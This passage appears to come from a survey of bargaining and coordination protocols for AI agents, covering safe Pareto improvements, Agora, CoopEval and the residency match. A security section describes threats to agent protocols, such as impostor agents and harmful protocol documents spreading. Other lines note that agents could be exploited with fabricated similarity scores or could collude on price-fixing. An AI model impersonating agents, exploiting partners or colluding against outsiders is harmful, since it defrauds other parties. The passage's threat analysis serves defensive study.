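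An option can be a focal point without being customary, as long as it stands out to everybody. Options that treat everyone equally often stand out. In Chicken, the drivers could both swerve or toss a coin over who gets to dare. Each option is worth 3 points on average to each driver, so they should have no trouble choosing between them. But a driver who expects to win would rather not agree to either.

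A platform can end the regress by imposing a protocol. If an online marketplace requires every seller's agent to use its auction, the agents can only choose whether to take part. But the platform can pick rules that suit itself, and its authority doesn't extend to other platforms, so agents from different platforms still have to settle whose rules apply. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols and reports that the field has no universally accepted standard. Many of the available protocols do similar things but can't work with one another.

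The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI developers could agree in advance on the standards their agents will use in bargaining. Developers have conflicting interests too, but they may find it easier to agree while they don't know which side of each dispute their agents will be on. A developer whose agents will be the row driver as often as the column driver gains nothing from a rule that favours row drivers. It might still reject a coin toss if it thought its agents were tougher than other developers' agents.

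The regress also stops at a choice with low stakes. Suppose two agents don't care which of two message formats they use, as long as they use the same one. If each picks at random and they try again after every mismatch, they need two attempts on average. If each attempt reduces their payoff by 0.01, they lose about 0.02 in total. If they can talk, one announcement is enough, because the listener has no reason to refuse.

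The regress argument is therefore weak when agents are indifferent between protocols or prefer the same one. When they prefer different protocols, they have a bargaining problem, even if every available protocol would make all of them better off.

### Choosing among safe improvements

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) seem to avoid this conflict, since players can accept one without agreeing on what would have happened by default. But many games have more than one SPI, which raises the question of which one to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem.

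In Chicken with Concede, the highest total payoff is 8 points, while the crash-free outcomes the drivers might reach by default each total 6. The drivers can share the extra 2 points in different ways. One token game adds 2 to all the row driver's payoffs and leaves the column driver's unchanged. Another does the reverse, and a third adds 1 to each driver's payoffs. All three are safe, and each gives the drivers the same gains however they play. But each driver prefers the token game that gives it both extra points, and if they can't agree, they play the original game and may crash.

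The drivers' beliefs can also put them in conflict. The token game described earlier, which halves each payoff and adds 2.5, mainly makes a crash less harmful. If all four outcomes of ordinary Chicken are equally likely, it raises each driver's average payoff by 2.5. No other safe token game raises either driver's average by more, so they have no reason to disagree. But a driver who is 95% sure of winning expects 4.65 from this token game and 6.3 from the one that adds 2 to its own payoffs. Players can see that an SPI improves on the original game without agreeing about the default, but they may have to agree about it to choose between two SPIs.

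Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often such conflicts arise in their 350,000 random games, again treating all outcomes of the reduced game as equally likely. The table gives the share of all games in which both players can gain and prefer the same SPI, and the share in which both can gain but prefer different ones. The last column shows how often their preferred SPIs differ among the games in which both can gain.

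| Type of commitment | Same favourite | Different favourites | Conflict when both can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreement | 4.9% | 2.7% | 35% |
| Single agreement with payments | 4.7% | 5.4% | 53% |
| Delegates with changed goals | 6.2% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Delegates with changed goals, plus payments | 4.7% | 7.4% | 61% |
| Token game | 4.9% | 3.2% | 39% |
| Token game with payments | 4.9% | 8.4% | 63% |

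Payments allow both players to gain in more games, but nearly all of the additional games involve a conflict. With token games, for example, payments raise the share of games with a conflict from 3.2% to 8.4%, while the share in which both players prefer the same SPI stays at 4.9%. Payments let players divide a gain in any proportion, so they can disagree about how to divide it. Delegates with changed goals, who can't make payments, offer mutual gains in the fewest games but almost never cause a conflict.

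Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how severe the conflicts are. Their concession ratio is the gain a player gets from the other player's favourite SPI, as a share of the most it could gain from any SPI. Their compromise ratio is the same share when the players use the SPI that maximises the product of their gains. If the drivers could choose only among the three token games that share out the extra 2 points, the concession ratio would be zero and the compromise ratio one half. In the random games, both ratios fell substantially when players could make payments.

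These measures assume that each player knows what every SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's worth to a player depends on that player's private beliefs, so a driver can exaggerate its confidence when choosing an SPI, just as it could when discussing a coin toss.

### A guaranteed minimum

Players who can't agree on the best improvement may still be able to get a smaller one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three time slots for a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

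If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. The renegotiating programs described earlier could replace this failure with a meeting. But in the simplest version, both programs must specify the same replacement. If one specifies slot 1 and the other slot 2, there is still no meeting.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements:

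1. Each program works out what would happen if both players made their usual demands.
2. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both players. The list may depend on the other program.
3. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players.
4. If the lists don't overlap, the programs make their usual demands.

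The proof shows that each player is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee both players their "Pareto meet minimum", the lowest payoff each gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, this is 1 for each employer, because the Pareto optimal outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them.

The first assistant risks nothing by listing slot 3 as a replacement for no meeting. Its employer would get at least 1 in any Pareto optimal outcome, and slot 3 gives the other employer no more than that employer's minimum. But the first employer could end up worse off if its assistant also listed a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each employer. A second assistant that would have accepted slot 1, for a payoff of 1, would now have a reason to refuse it and hold out for the coin toss. The first employer would then get 2 instead of 3.

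The list has to depend on the other program for a similar reason. If the first assistant always listed slot 3, the selection rule might pick it even when the other assistant would have accepted something better for the first employer. With a conditional list, the first assistant can offer slot 3 only when its employer would otherwise do worse.

Both programs also need the same selection rule, but the choice of rule matters little, because a player can adopt the other player's rule and adjust its own list to get the same result as if the other player had adopted its rule. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

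The guaranteed minimum can be far below what is available. In the scheduling game, it gives the employers a total of 2 out of a possible 4. In Chicken, it gives each driver 1 instead of the −9 from a crash, for a total of 2 out of a possible 6. The drivers may have to reach 1 each through a lottery in which they still crash one time in six. The proof can't be strengthened to guarantee a higher minimum, because players with incompatible expectations may fail to improve on this one even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

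The proof also assumes players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, or respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing other outcomes they would have liked. It further assumes that a player who is indifferent about listing an outcome will list it. These assumptions seem reasonable for players who care only about their payoffs, since they gain nothing by punishing a player for listing its minimum. The assumptions could fail if one side treats any flexibility as weakness and responds by demanding more.

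### Different notions of fairness

Agents may disagree even when all of them are trying to be fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and Lyzhov (2021) observe that researchers typically test learning agents in games with a single cooperative outcome that every agent can accept. But many real problems have several Pareto optimal outcomes that the agents rank differently. In these problems, agents that have learned different cooperative norms may fail to cooperate.

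The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example using LOLA, a learning algorithm whose agents consider how their behaviour affects what others learn. Researchers paired agents from separate training runs to imitate agents from different developers. In a repeated game where two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, the agents often reached outcomes that both could have improved on. This did not happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

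Suppose two agents must choose between plan X, which gives them 10 and 2, and plan Y, which gives them 5 and 4. If they can't agree, each gets 1. One agent's norm is to maximise the total, so it insists on X, which yields 12 rather than 9, while the other's norm is to do the best for whoever gets least, so it insists on Y. Each sees the other's insistence as a refusal to cooperate, and they end up with 1 each.

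Stastny and Lyzhov propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their experiments, these agents cooperated significantly more. In the example, the first agent gets 5 instead of 1 if it adapts to a partner that will only accept Y.

However, flexible agents can be exploited. If the first agent always gives in, even a partner that could have accepted X can get 4 instead of 2 by insisting on Y. To remove this incentive, the first agent has to refuse Y more than two-thirds of the time. But then it averages less than 2.33 with a partner that really can't accept X, instead of the 5 it would get by always giving in. Stastny and Lyzhov conclude that adaptive norms can't remove this trade-off between cooperating with more partners and being harder to exploit.

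The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one way to implement such agents. Developers train a separate policy for each of several bargaining solutions, and the agents use a "meta-bargaining" protocol to choose among them. The developers must still agree on at least the meta-bargaining protocol, so that their agents all use the same one.

### Roles and message formats

Several existing systems handle the practical side of adopting a protocol. Pippi, designed by Christie and colleagues, assigns agents to roles. In their wedding example, the proposer names a ceremony, which is itself a protocol, and says who would take which role. If the other person accepts, the proposer books a judge. The proposer can wait until the last moment to invite a witness, so the witness isn't involved unnecessarily if the plans fall through. The witness needs to know only a general protocol, in which a judge requests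 approval and the witness signs or objects, and not the rest of the ceremony.

Designers can generate the invitations automatically from the ceremony's rules. An algorithm works out which roles send messages to which, and ranks each role by its distance from the role that starts the process. Agents then invite the more distant roles they will deal with. In a court wedding, the proposer invites the partner and the judge, and the judge invites the witness. Filling these four roles takes three invitations, and in general recruitment adds about one message per role.

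In Pippi, the regress stops at contacts that the designer gives each agent in advance, such as the address of a central registry. Christie and colleagues leave each agent to decide whether to accept a role. That may be enough when the role is to witness a signature, but agents can disagree about who should take which role. For example, if a protocol for Chicken has one role that dares and another that swerves, both drivers will want the daring role.

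Agora, the system built by Marro and colleagues, helps agents agree on message formats. In a small demonstration, an agent for a tour company asks a weather agent for a forecast in plain English. Using a language model for every request is expensive, so the agents negotiate a format in which the tour agent sends a place and a date, and the weather agent replies with the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather. The agents record this in a protocol document, a plain-text description of the rules. Each then writes a short program to handle its side of the exchange without a language model.

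A hash, a short code computed from the document's text, identifies each protocol document. Agents can therefore refer to the same document without a central authority to name it, and a new agent can download the document and adopt the format. The agents can return to natural language if a program fails or for unusual requests. In the demonstration, negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in natural language cost 2 cents on average, so the agents saved money from the third use onward.

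Marro and colleagues also tested a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents offering services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The agents shared protocol documents through three databases. With Agora, the 1,000 requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only natural language. The agents also formed chains that nobody had planned. In one, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service asked another agent about traffic, although none of them had information about the whole chain.

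The saving depends on how often agents repeat similar requests, because a format they use only once costs more than it saves. The test also made coordination easy, because the researchers had told the agents which others they could contact and the agents had no reason to disagree about formats.

The Agent Network Protocol adds a testing stage to a similar process. Chang and colleagues describe these steps:

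1. One agent explains in natural language what it needs and proposes one or more communication protocols.
2. The other agent accepts, refuses or makes a counterproposal, and they continue until they agree or the negotiation fails.
3. Each agent generates code for the agreed protocol.
4. The agents test their code together.
5. They start using the protocol, and negotiate again if their needs change.

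Agents can save the result of a negotiation and share it with others, so they don't need to negotiate every time. However, Chang and colleagues say it is still an open question how to give agents an economic incentive to share their results and settle on common protocols.

This process has no rule for breaking a deadlock. That may not matter much for message formats, since two agents that want to exchange weather data care more about having a common format than about which one they use. But if agents used the same process to choose how to split a profit, each could keep rejecting the other's proposals.

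Even a common format may not be enough for agents to understand each other. *Beyond Message Passing* examines 18 agent protocols and finds that most are good at delivering and structuring messages but offer little support for clarifying what those messages mean. An agent asked to book a flight to Springfield may parse the request correctly and still choose the wrong Springfield. Negotiated formats are still uncommon. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols, found that only two let agents negotiate formats while running, and described Agora as not ready for production use.

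Even perfect understanding wouldn't give agents a reason to keep an agreement, so Agora alone can't help two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Marro has since worked with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa on agreements that agents do have a reason to keep. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview for ARIA, the British research agency that funded the project, Marro reports that two language-model agents can negotiate a useful contract and enforce it themselves by writing it as a smart contract and deploying it on a blockchain. Agents can negotiate a contract in seconds, while people may take months or years, so contracts could become worthwhile for much smaller transactions.

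Marro's claim that nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement is too strong, given the attacks on blockchains described earlier. A smart contract also can't enforce a promise about something it can't check. For example, if one agent buys survey results from another, a smart contract can hold the payment and release it when a file with the agreed hash arrives, but it can't verify that the survey took place.

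The agents also have to agree on a price. If the survey results are worth 8 to the buyer and cost the seller 2 to produce, any price between 2 and 8 benefits both. Fast negotiation lets them exchange many offers, but it also makes it easier to hold out for a better price. Marro's next goal is for 10, 100 or 1,000 agents to negotiate agreements and design whole collaboration protocols. That process would be a selecting metaprotocol in the full sense, but larger groups would have more ways to disagree about how to share the gains.

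Mistakes in a contract do more harm when it is enforced automatically, so agents have good reason to check a protocol before running it. The Pact language is meant for such checks. A check might show, for example, that a wedding protocol would get stuck if the witness objected. But a protocol can run perfectly and still not change incentives enough to affect what agents do. In the contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, anyone who cooperates collects 2 from the other prisoner. If the agents set this payment at 0.5, the contract would run as written, but a prisoner with a cooperative partner would get 3.5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. To catch this error, a checker would need the prisoners' payoffs as well as the contract's code.

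### Security weaknesses

Negotiating protocols also gives attackers new opportunities. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks of four agent protocols, including Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. Its ratings are based on the protocols' designs rather than on actual attacks, because there have been few public deployments.

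Agora's design assumes cooperative agents. Agents declare their own identities, so an impostor could join a negotiation under another agent's name. An agent can use the hash to check that a protocol document is the one the sender referred to, but not that its author is trustworthy or its rules are safe to follow. Since agents pass documents on to one another, a harmful document could spread widely. Agents might also keep accepting an old version after others have corrected a flaw in it.

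Anbiaee and colleagues generally rate the Agent Network Protocol as less risky, largely because it ties identities to cryptographic keys. The protocol also requires a person to approve high-risk actions such as transferring money. However, it doesn't force agents to use up-to-date versions, and some software that agents rely on may go unverified.

Verified identities could also help agents track who breaks agreements. But Chang and colleagues recommend that users protect their privacy by having separate identities for different activities. If other agents can't link these identities, an agent could still use multiple names to abuse reputation systems and VCG auctions in the ways described earlier.

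## Experiments that test one protocol on several problems

Most of the results so far assume that players work out their best strategies and carry them out without error. Real agents may not do this, and a few researchers have tested the same protocol on several problems with agents built on language models.

### What a fair test needs

To test generality, experimenters have to change the problem while keeping the protocol and the agents the same. If they rewrite the protocol's rules or the prompts for each problem, good results may only show that they are good at writing rules and prompts. For the same reason, they should include some problems that nobody used while developing the protocol.

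Each game also needs a run without the protocol, because agents may do well in a Stag Hunt whether or not they have a mediator. To compare games, experimenters need a common scale, such as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average payoff} - \text{payoff if all defect}}{\text{payoff if all cooperate} - \text{payoff if all defect}}$$

Without a common scale for scores, a game with payoffs of up to 20 points counts for far more in the average than a game with payoffs of up to 2. Even with a common scale, an average can hide a game in which the protocol does harm, so the scores for individual games matter too.

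An experiment reveals little about a protocol's weaknesses if every agent tries to make the protocol work. A demanding test would include agents that benefit from exploiting loopholes, for example by proposing a lopsided contract.

### How CoopEval works

Tewolde and colleagues meet several of these conditions in CoopEval, which compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. By their theorem, all four can sustain the same cooperative outcomes in equilibrium. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games:

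- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep a point or put it in a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point contributed.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5 and gain by slightly undercutting each other, like the two agents that choose a service quality.
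- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner who can quadruple it decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- **Stag Hunt.** This served as a check, and the averages leave it out.

With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, they met new partners each time. One reputation design showed a partner's recent record, and the other also showed the records of that partner's past partners and of those partners' partners. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed designs, voted on them, and then each decided whether to use the winning design.

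### Scores in each game

The table gives the average score of all six models, from 0 if everybody defects to 1 if everybody cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation, extended records | Reputation, short records | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
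| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.072 | 0.227 | 0.321 | 0.587 | 0.695 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

The ranking in the bottom row doesn't hold in every game. Repetition did best in the Trust game, and both reputation designs scored slightly below no mechanism in the Traveler's Dilemma, though by less than the margin of error. Contracts beat mediation by only 0.01 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.04 in the Traveler's Dilemma, also too little to distinguish them. Nearly all of contracts' average lead over mediation comes from the public goods game.

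The ranking is almost reversed in the Stag Hunt. Every mechanism helped, but contracts, which worked best in the dilemmas, helped least. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two reputation designs.

Averages over models can also hide losses by individual models. In the public goods game, Claude's average fell from 1.04 points without a mechanism to 0.85 with contracts, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everybody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" with contracts. Claude's average with contracts has a wide margin of error (0.62 either way), so a single bad contract may account for the loss. Even so, a mechanism that scores 0.88 may not be a Pareto improvement for the agents that use it.

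### Selection among models

Users may abandon models that earn little, so Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that starts with equal shares of all six models. At each of 1,000 steps, the models that earn more against the current mix gain a larger share. With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because the simulation eliminated the only model that often cooperated. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. The simulation doesn't suit the reputation mechanism, where partners change every round.

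This is encouraging, because it means cooperative play can survive competition between selfish users. But the simulation only changes how common six existing models are. It can't produce a new model trained to exploit contracts, which competition might lead to in practice.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but agents still have to find it. With repetition or reputation, each agent must devise a suitable strategy. With mediation or contracts, one good proposal can be enough, because the other agents only have to recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts until selection removed the weaker models.

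Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and how to respond. An agent can read the new payoffs directly from a contract, whereas an agent using reputation has to interpret others' histories and guess how they will interpret its own. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. The extended records made the results worse, although in theory they should help.

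Other results suggest that the models didn't understand reputation well. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with short records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 80% and then 90% lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.41 and then 0.32, even though a longer future should make cooperation more attractive.

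Legibility may also explain where contracts did poorly. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. In the Trust game, where the two players have different roles, only 50% to 67% of the contracts proposed by each model except Claude made cooperation stable. In the Stag Hunt, GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only 3.53 points each with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models.

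Tewolde cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two implementations of each mechanism. The reputation designs gave agents no shared rule for judging a record, such as the "good" and "bad" labels in the theorem's proof, and adding one might change the ranking. The mediators had to play the same action for everyone who delegated, so in Chicken they couldn't have one driver dare and the other swerve. But contracts had an advantage they would often lack elsewhere, because enforcement was perfect and free.

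The choice of games also favoured agreement, because one outcome in each stands out as the cooperative one. The games were also somewhat familiar to the models. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but in one recorded response Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did best in that game partly because their training data contained so much about it.

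### Signals of similarity

An agent might also cooperate because its partner thinks the way it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their decision-making was to their partners', on a scale from 0% to 100%. Suppose a partner copies your choice with probability $s$ and otherwise defects. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating then yields $2s$ on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better if $s$ is above one half. The argument is controversial because your choice doesn't cause your partner's. A player who considers only what its choice causes will defect whatever the similarity score.

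Six of the nine models acted in line with the argument. They defected at a score of 0% and cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and GPT-4o chose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

The effect of the score varied between games. In the public goods game, only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates, perhaps because both partners have to do the same. If each copies an agent with probability 50%, both do so only 25% of the time. In the Stag Hunt, most models already hunted stag, and low scores discouraged some of them. In Chicken, Gemma 4 31B always drove straight when the score was 0%. Some models reasoned that a completely different driver would do the opposite, but two Gemma agents shown that score would both drive straight and crash.

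A score is useful only if it helps predict how the partner will play. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, which included moral dilemmas and difficult exam questions. Two were controls based on die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma largely ignored the random scores, though even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones, which anyone able to fabricate a score could exploit.

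The models also overestimated their similarity. They often answered the exam questions differently, but rated one another as highly similar after reading each other's answers and explanations. Their scaled score in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.62 when the similarity score was based on these ratings, but only 0.02 when it was based on actual agreement between answers. The models therefore did better with the less accurate measure, but a defector could exploit their overestimate.

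Kundu and colleagues rank similarity signals among the top three mechanisms, with the best version tied with contracts. But that ranking compares the signals' scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which reach 0.80, with the other mechanisms' averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition scored 0.77 and mediation 0.83. The best of the 16 versions of similarity signals falls between them, and the other 15 fall below repetition. Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models.

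### The Ripple Effect Protocol

*Ripple Effect Protocol* reports tests on problems that differ from one another more than CoopEval's games do. In this protocol, an agent sends its neighbours its decision and a "sensitivity", which describes how the decision would change if conditions changed. A wholesaler might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. The protocol combines these messages into a few shared variables, such as a target inventory, which guide the next round of decisions.

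In the baseline, agents exchanged decisions and reasons but no sensitivities. Both versions used Claude 3 Haiku, with three to five trials of each set-up.

| Problem | Measure | Baseline | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage supply chain | Total cost | $7,300 | $4,251 |
| Four-stage supply chain | Rounds to settle after demand doubled | More than 10 | 3 to 4 |
| Group film outing, 20 agents | Highest level of agreement | 35% | 70% to 75% |
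| Fishery with 12 companies | Sustainability | – | 25.2% above baseline |
| Fishery with 12 companies | Health of the fish population | – | 28.9% above baseline |

In the film problem, agents with different budgets and schedules had to agree on a time and a price. The protocol achieved a similar level of agreement when 60% of the links between agents were missing, but took nine rounds instead of four. In the fishery problem, it kept fish stocks above the critical level for two more seasons but did not prevent the collapse. The companies also avoided the 2.5% loss they made in the baseline.

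The protocol produced large gains on three quite different problems, but it wasn't entirely the same in each. The experimenters chose the shared variables for each problem (inventory targets, fishing quotas, or times and prices) and gave the model problem-specific instructions for combining messages. For the film outing, they also added a rule that takes the median of the agents' proposals. A new problem would need similar choices, so the tests support a general template more than a finished general protocol. The gains also can't be compared across problems, because the measures have no common scale.

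The tests also assumed that agents were honest, which matters most in the fishery. The protocol doesn't punish a company that says it will hold back if others do and then sends out every boat. Claude 3 Haiku may have kept such promises, but the newer models in CoopEval defected almost every time when nothing rewarded cooperation. A useful follow-up would repeat the fishery test with models that are told to maximise their own profit and are free to lie.

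### What a speed-up can show

A protocol can also save time without changing anybody's incentives. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a protocol for agents that work for different people on the same files or plans. Each agent announces what it intends to change, and a coordinator flags overlaps before work begins. In one test, three Claude agents reviewed a change to connected parts of a program. They took 131.76 seconds when they worked one after another and 27.38 seconds with the protocol, which is 4.8 times faster. Time spent waiting and redoing work fell from 68.65 seconds to 3.02.

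This result comes from a single run of a single task, and Qian and colleagues do not generalise from it. The baseline is also weak because it forced the agents to take turns. Working in parallel would have saved time even without announcements, so the test doesn't show how much of the saving came from the protocol.

In a second demonstration, Qian and colleagues have agents for a father, a mother and a child plan a five-day trip. The agents agreed to spend one night in a boutique hotel and the next camping. The same message types worked for both code and trip planning, which is evidence that the protocol can be used for different kinds of problems. The demonstration had no baseline, though, so it isn't clear whether the protocol produced a better trip than the agents would have arranged by ordinary conversation.

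### What remains untested

None of these four studies developed a protocol on one set of games and then tested it unchanged on another. Kundu and colleagues revised the wording of their similarity message several times after reading the models' reasoning. This was sensible, but it makes testing the message on new games and models more important. The games in all four studies are also far less varied than Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, which no agents played.

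CoopEval didn't test a selecting metaprotocol either, because the experimenters assigned the mechanism. Selecting the best mechanism for each of the four dilemmas would have raised the agents' average score to at most 0.83, from 0.80 with contracts alone. Selection would have mattered more in the Stag Hunt, where the best mechanism beat contracts by 0.63 points. It might also help more in a more varied set of games, especially if contracts were impossible in some of them.

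CoopEval tested selfish models, but not models trained to deceive partners or find flaws in proposals, so it also leaves open how well the mechanisms withstand deliberate exploitation. Tewolde reports that work is under way on whether the mechanisms protect weaker agents from stronger ones, and whether they also make it easier to collude against outsiders. CoopEval's score includes only the players' payoffs, so it would count successful price-fixing as cooperation.

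ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme with nearly £50 million in funding, will include an Arena where some teams earn rewards for demonstrating such weaknesses and others compete to run successful organisations. Agents will run the organisations in a small economy, where they will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA expects to open the Arena in early 2027, with a prize pool of several million pounds. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes tools that "generalise across fields and tasks" among its criteria for success.

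The Arena should therefore provide hostile partners and problems that nobody specified in advance, both of which CoopEval lacks. But it may be worse than CoopEval at isolating a protocol's effect. If a team wins with its own model, strategy and protocol, observers won't know how much the protocol contributed unless somebody runs the same agents without it. Teams may also tailor their tools to this one economy, so the tools would still need testing on other problems.

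Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would list a mechanism's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, the implementation tested, its performance and any safety failures. The card for CoopEval's contracts would show that agents need enforceable payments, that scores in four dilemmas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, and that contracts helped least in the Stag Hunt. It could also record that nobody had yet tested the contracts against agents trained to exploit them. A designer could check whether a new problem resembles the ones on the card before relying on the average score.

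## When a bespoke protocol does better

When no existing protocol suits a problem, a designer can write a new one. Economists did this for two large markets in the 1990s, when they redesigned the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals and helped the US government auction radio spectrum rights. Standard methods existed for both problems, but each left out something that mattered a great deal to the participants.

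### The residency match

New doctors in the United States start in a hospital job called a residency. By the 1940s, hospitals were competing for students by hiring them two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, recounts that medical schools stopped this by withholding transcripts until an agreed date. Students then held on to their offers as long as possible, hoping for better ones, which led to hasty decisions and broken agreements. Since the early 1950s, a clearinghouse now called the National Resident Matching Program has matched students to hospitals using ranked lists from both sides.

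The standard method for matching applicants to hospitals is deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. A hospital can drop an applicant it was keeping if it receives a better application. The matches become final when nobody has another application to make. The result is stable, meaning no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. If an applicant prefers another hospital, that hospital has already turned them down for people it liked better.

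Stability matters because it removes the reason to make private deals. In an experiment that Roth describes, groups of 12 people played firms and workers who could match early at a cost or wait for a clearinghouse. Early matching became less common when the clearinghouse used a stable method that had succeeded in Edinburgh, but not when it used an unstable one that had failed in Newcastle.

Deferred acceptance takes a separate list from each applicant, so it can't handle couples who need two jobs near each other. Before 1983, a couple had to name a "leading member". The clearinghouse matched that person first, then removed distant jobs from the partner's list. A couple might get one excellent and one terrible job in Boston, although two hospitals in New York would have hired them. Many couples arranged jobs outside the match, but returned after a new rule let them rank pairs of jobs.

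But when couples can rank pairs of places, there may be no stable matching. Suppose City Hospital and Lake Hospital have one place each. Dana and Eli are a couple who will accept places only if Dana goes to City and Eli goes to Lake. Farah is single and prefers City to Lake. City prefers Dana to Farah, and Lake prefers Farah to Eli.

| Who gets the jobs | Who would break the arrangement |
|---|---|
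| Dana at City, Eli at Lake | Farah and Lake, which prefers her to Eli |
| Farah at City | Dana and Eli, since City prefers Dana and Lake has a free place |
| Farah at Lake | Farah and City, which has a free place |
| Nobody | Farah and either hospital |

Roth and Peranson therefore had to design an algorithm that was not guaranteed to succeed (*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, 1999). It adds applicants one at a time. If one member of a couple loses a provisional place, the other gives up theirs too. The algorithm then checks whether anyone the second hospital rejected earlier would now like the vacated place. These corrections can repeat indefinitely, so the algorithm also has to detect loops.

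Roth and Peranson tested versions of the algorithm on real lists from earlier years. Each year had more than 20,000 applicants, about 4% of them in couples. Every version found a stable matching. Adding couples after single applicants caused the fewest loops, and changing the order never affected more than 12 applicants in a year. The clearinghouse first used the new algorithm in 1998.

In *Matching with Couples*, Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013) offer an explanation for this success. They prove that the chance that a stable matching exists approaches 100% as a market grows, provided that the number of couples grows slowly enough and applicants' lists stay short enough. In their simulations, a stable matching existed at least 96% of the time in markets with 2,000 or more places when the number of couples was the square root of the number of places.

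The rule for couples still matters. NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026) reports that 1,258 couples took part, with a match rate of 93.0%. AMA's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026) reports that 48,050 applicants submitted ranked lists, so about 5% of them applied as part of a couple.

A bespoke protocol can become a general one for a narrow class of problems. Kojima and colleagues report that more than 40 clearinghouses have used the algorithm, including one for psychology internships. APPIC (2026), the association that runs the internship match, reports that both members of all 16 couples found places in the first phase of the 2026 match, although the partners in three couples were placed more than 1,000 miles apart.

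### Spectrum auctions

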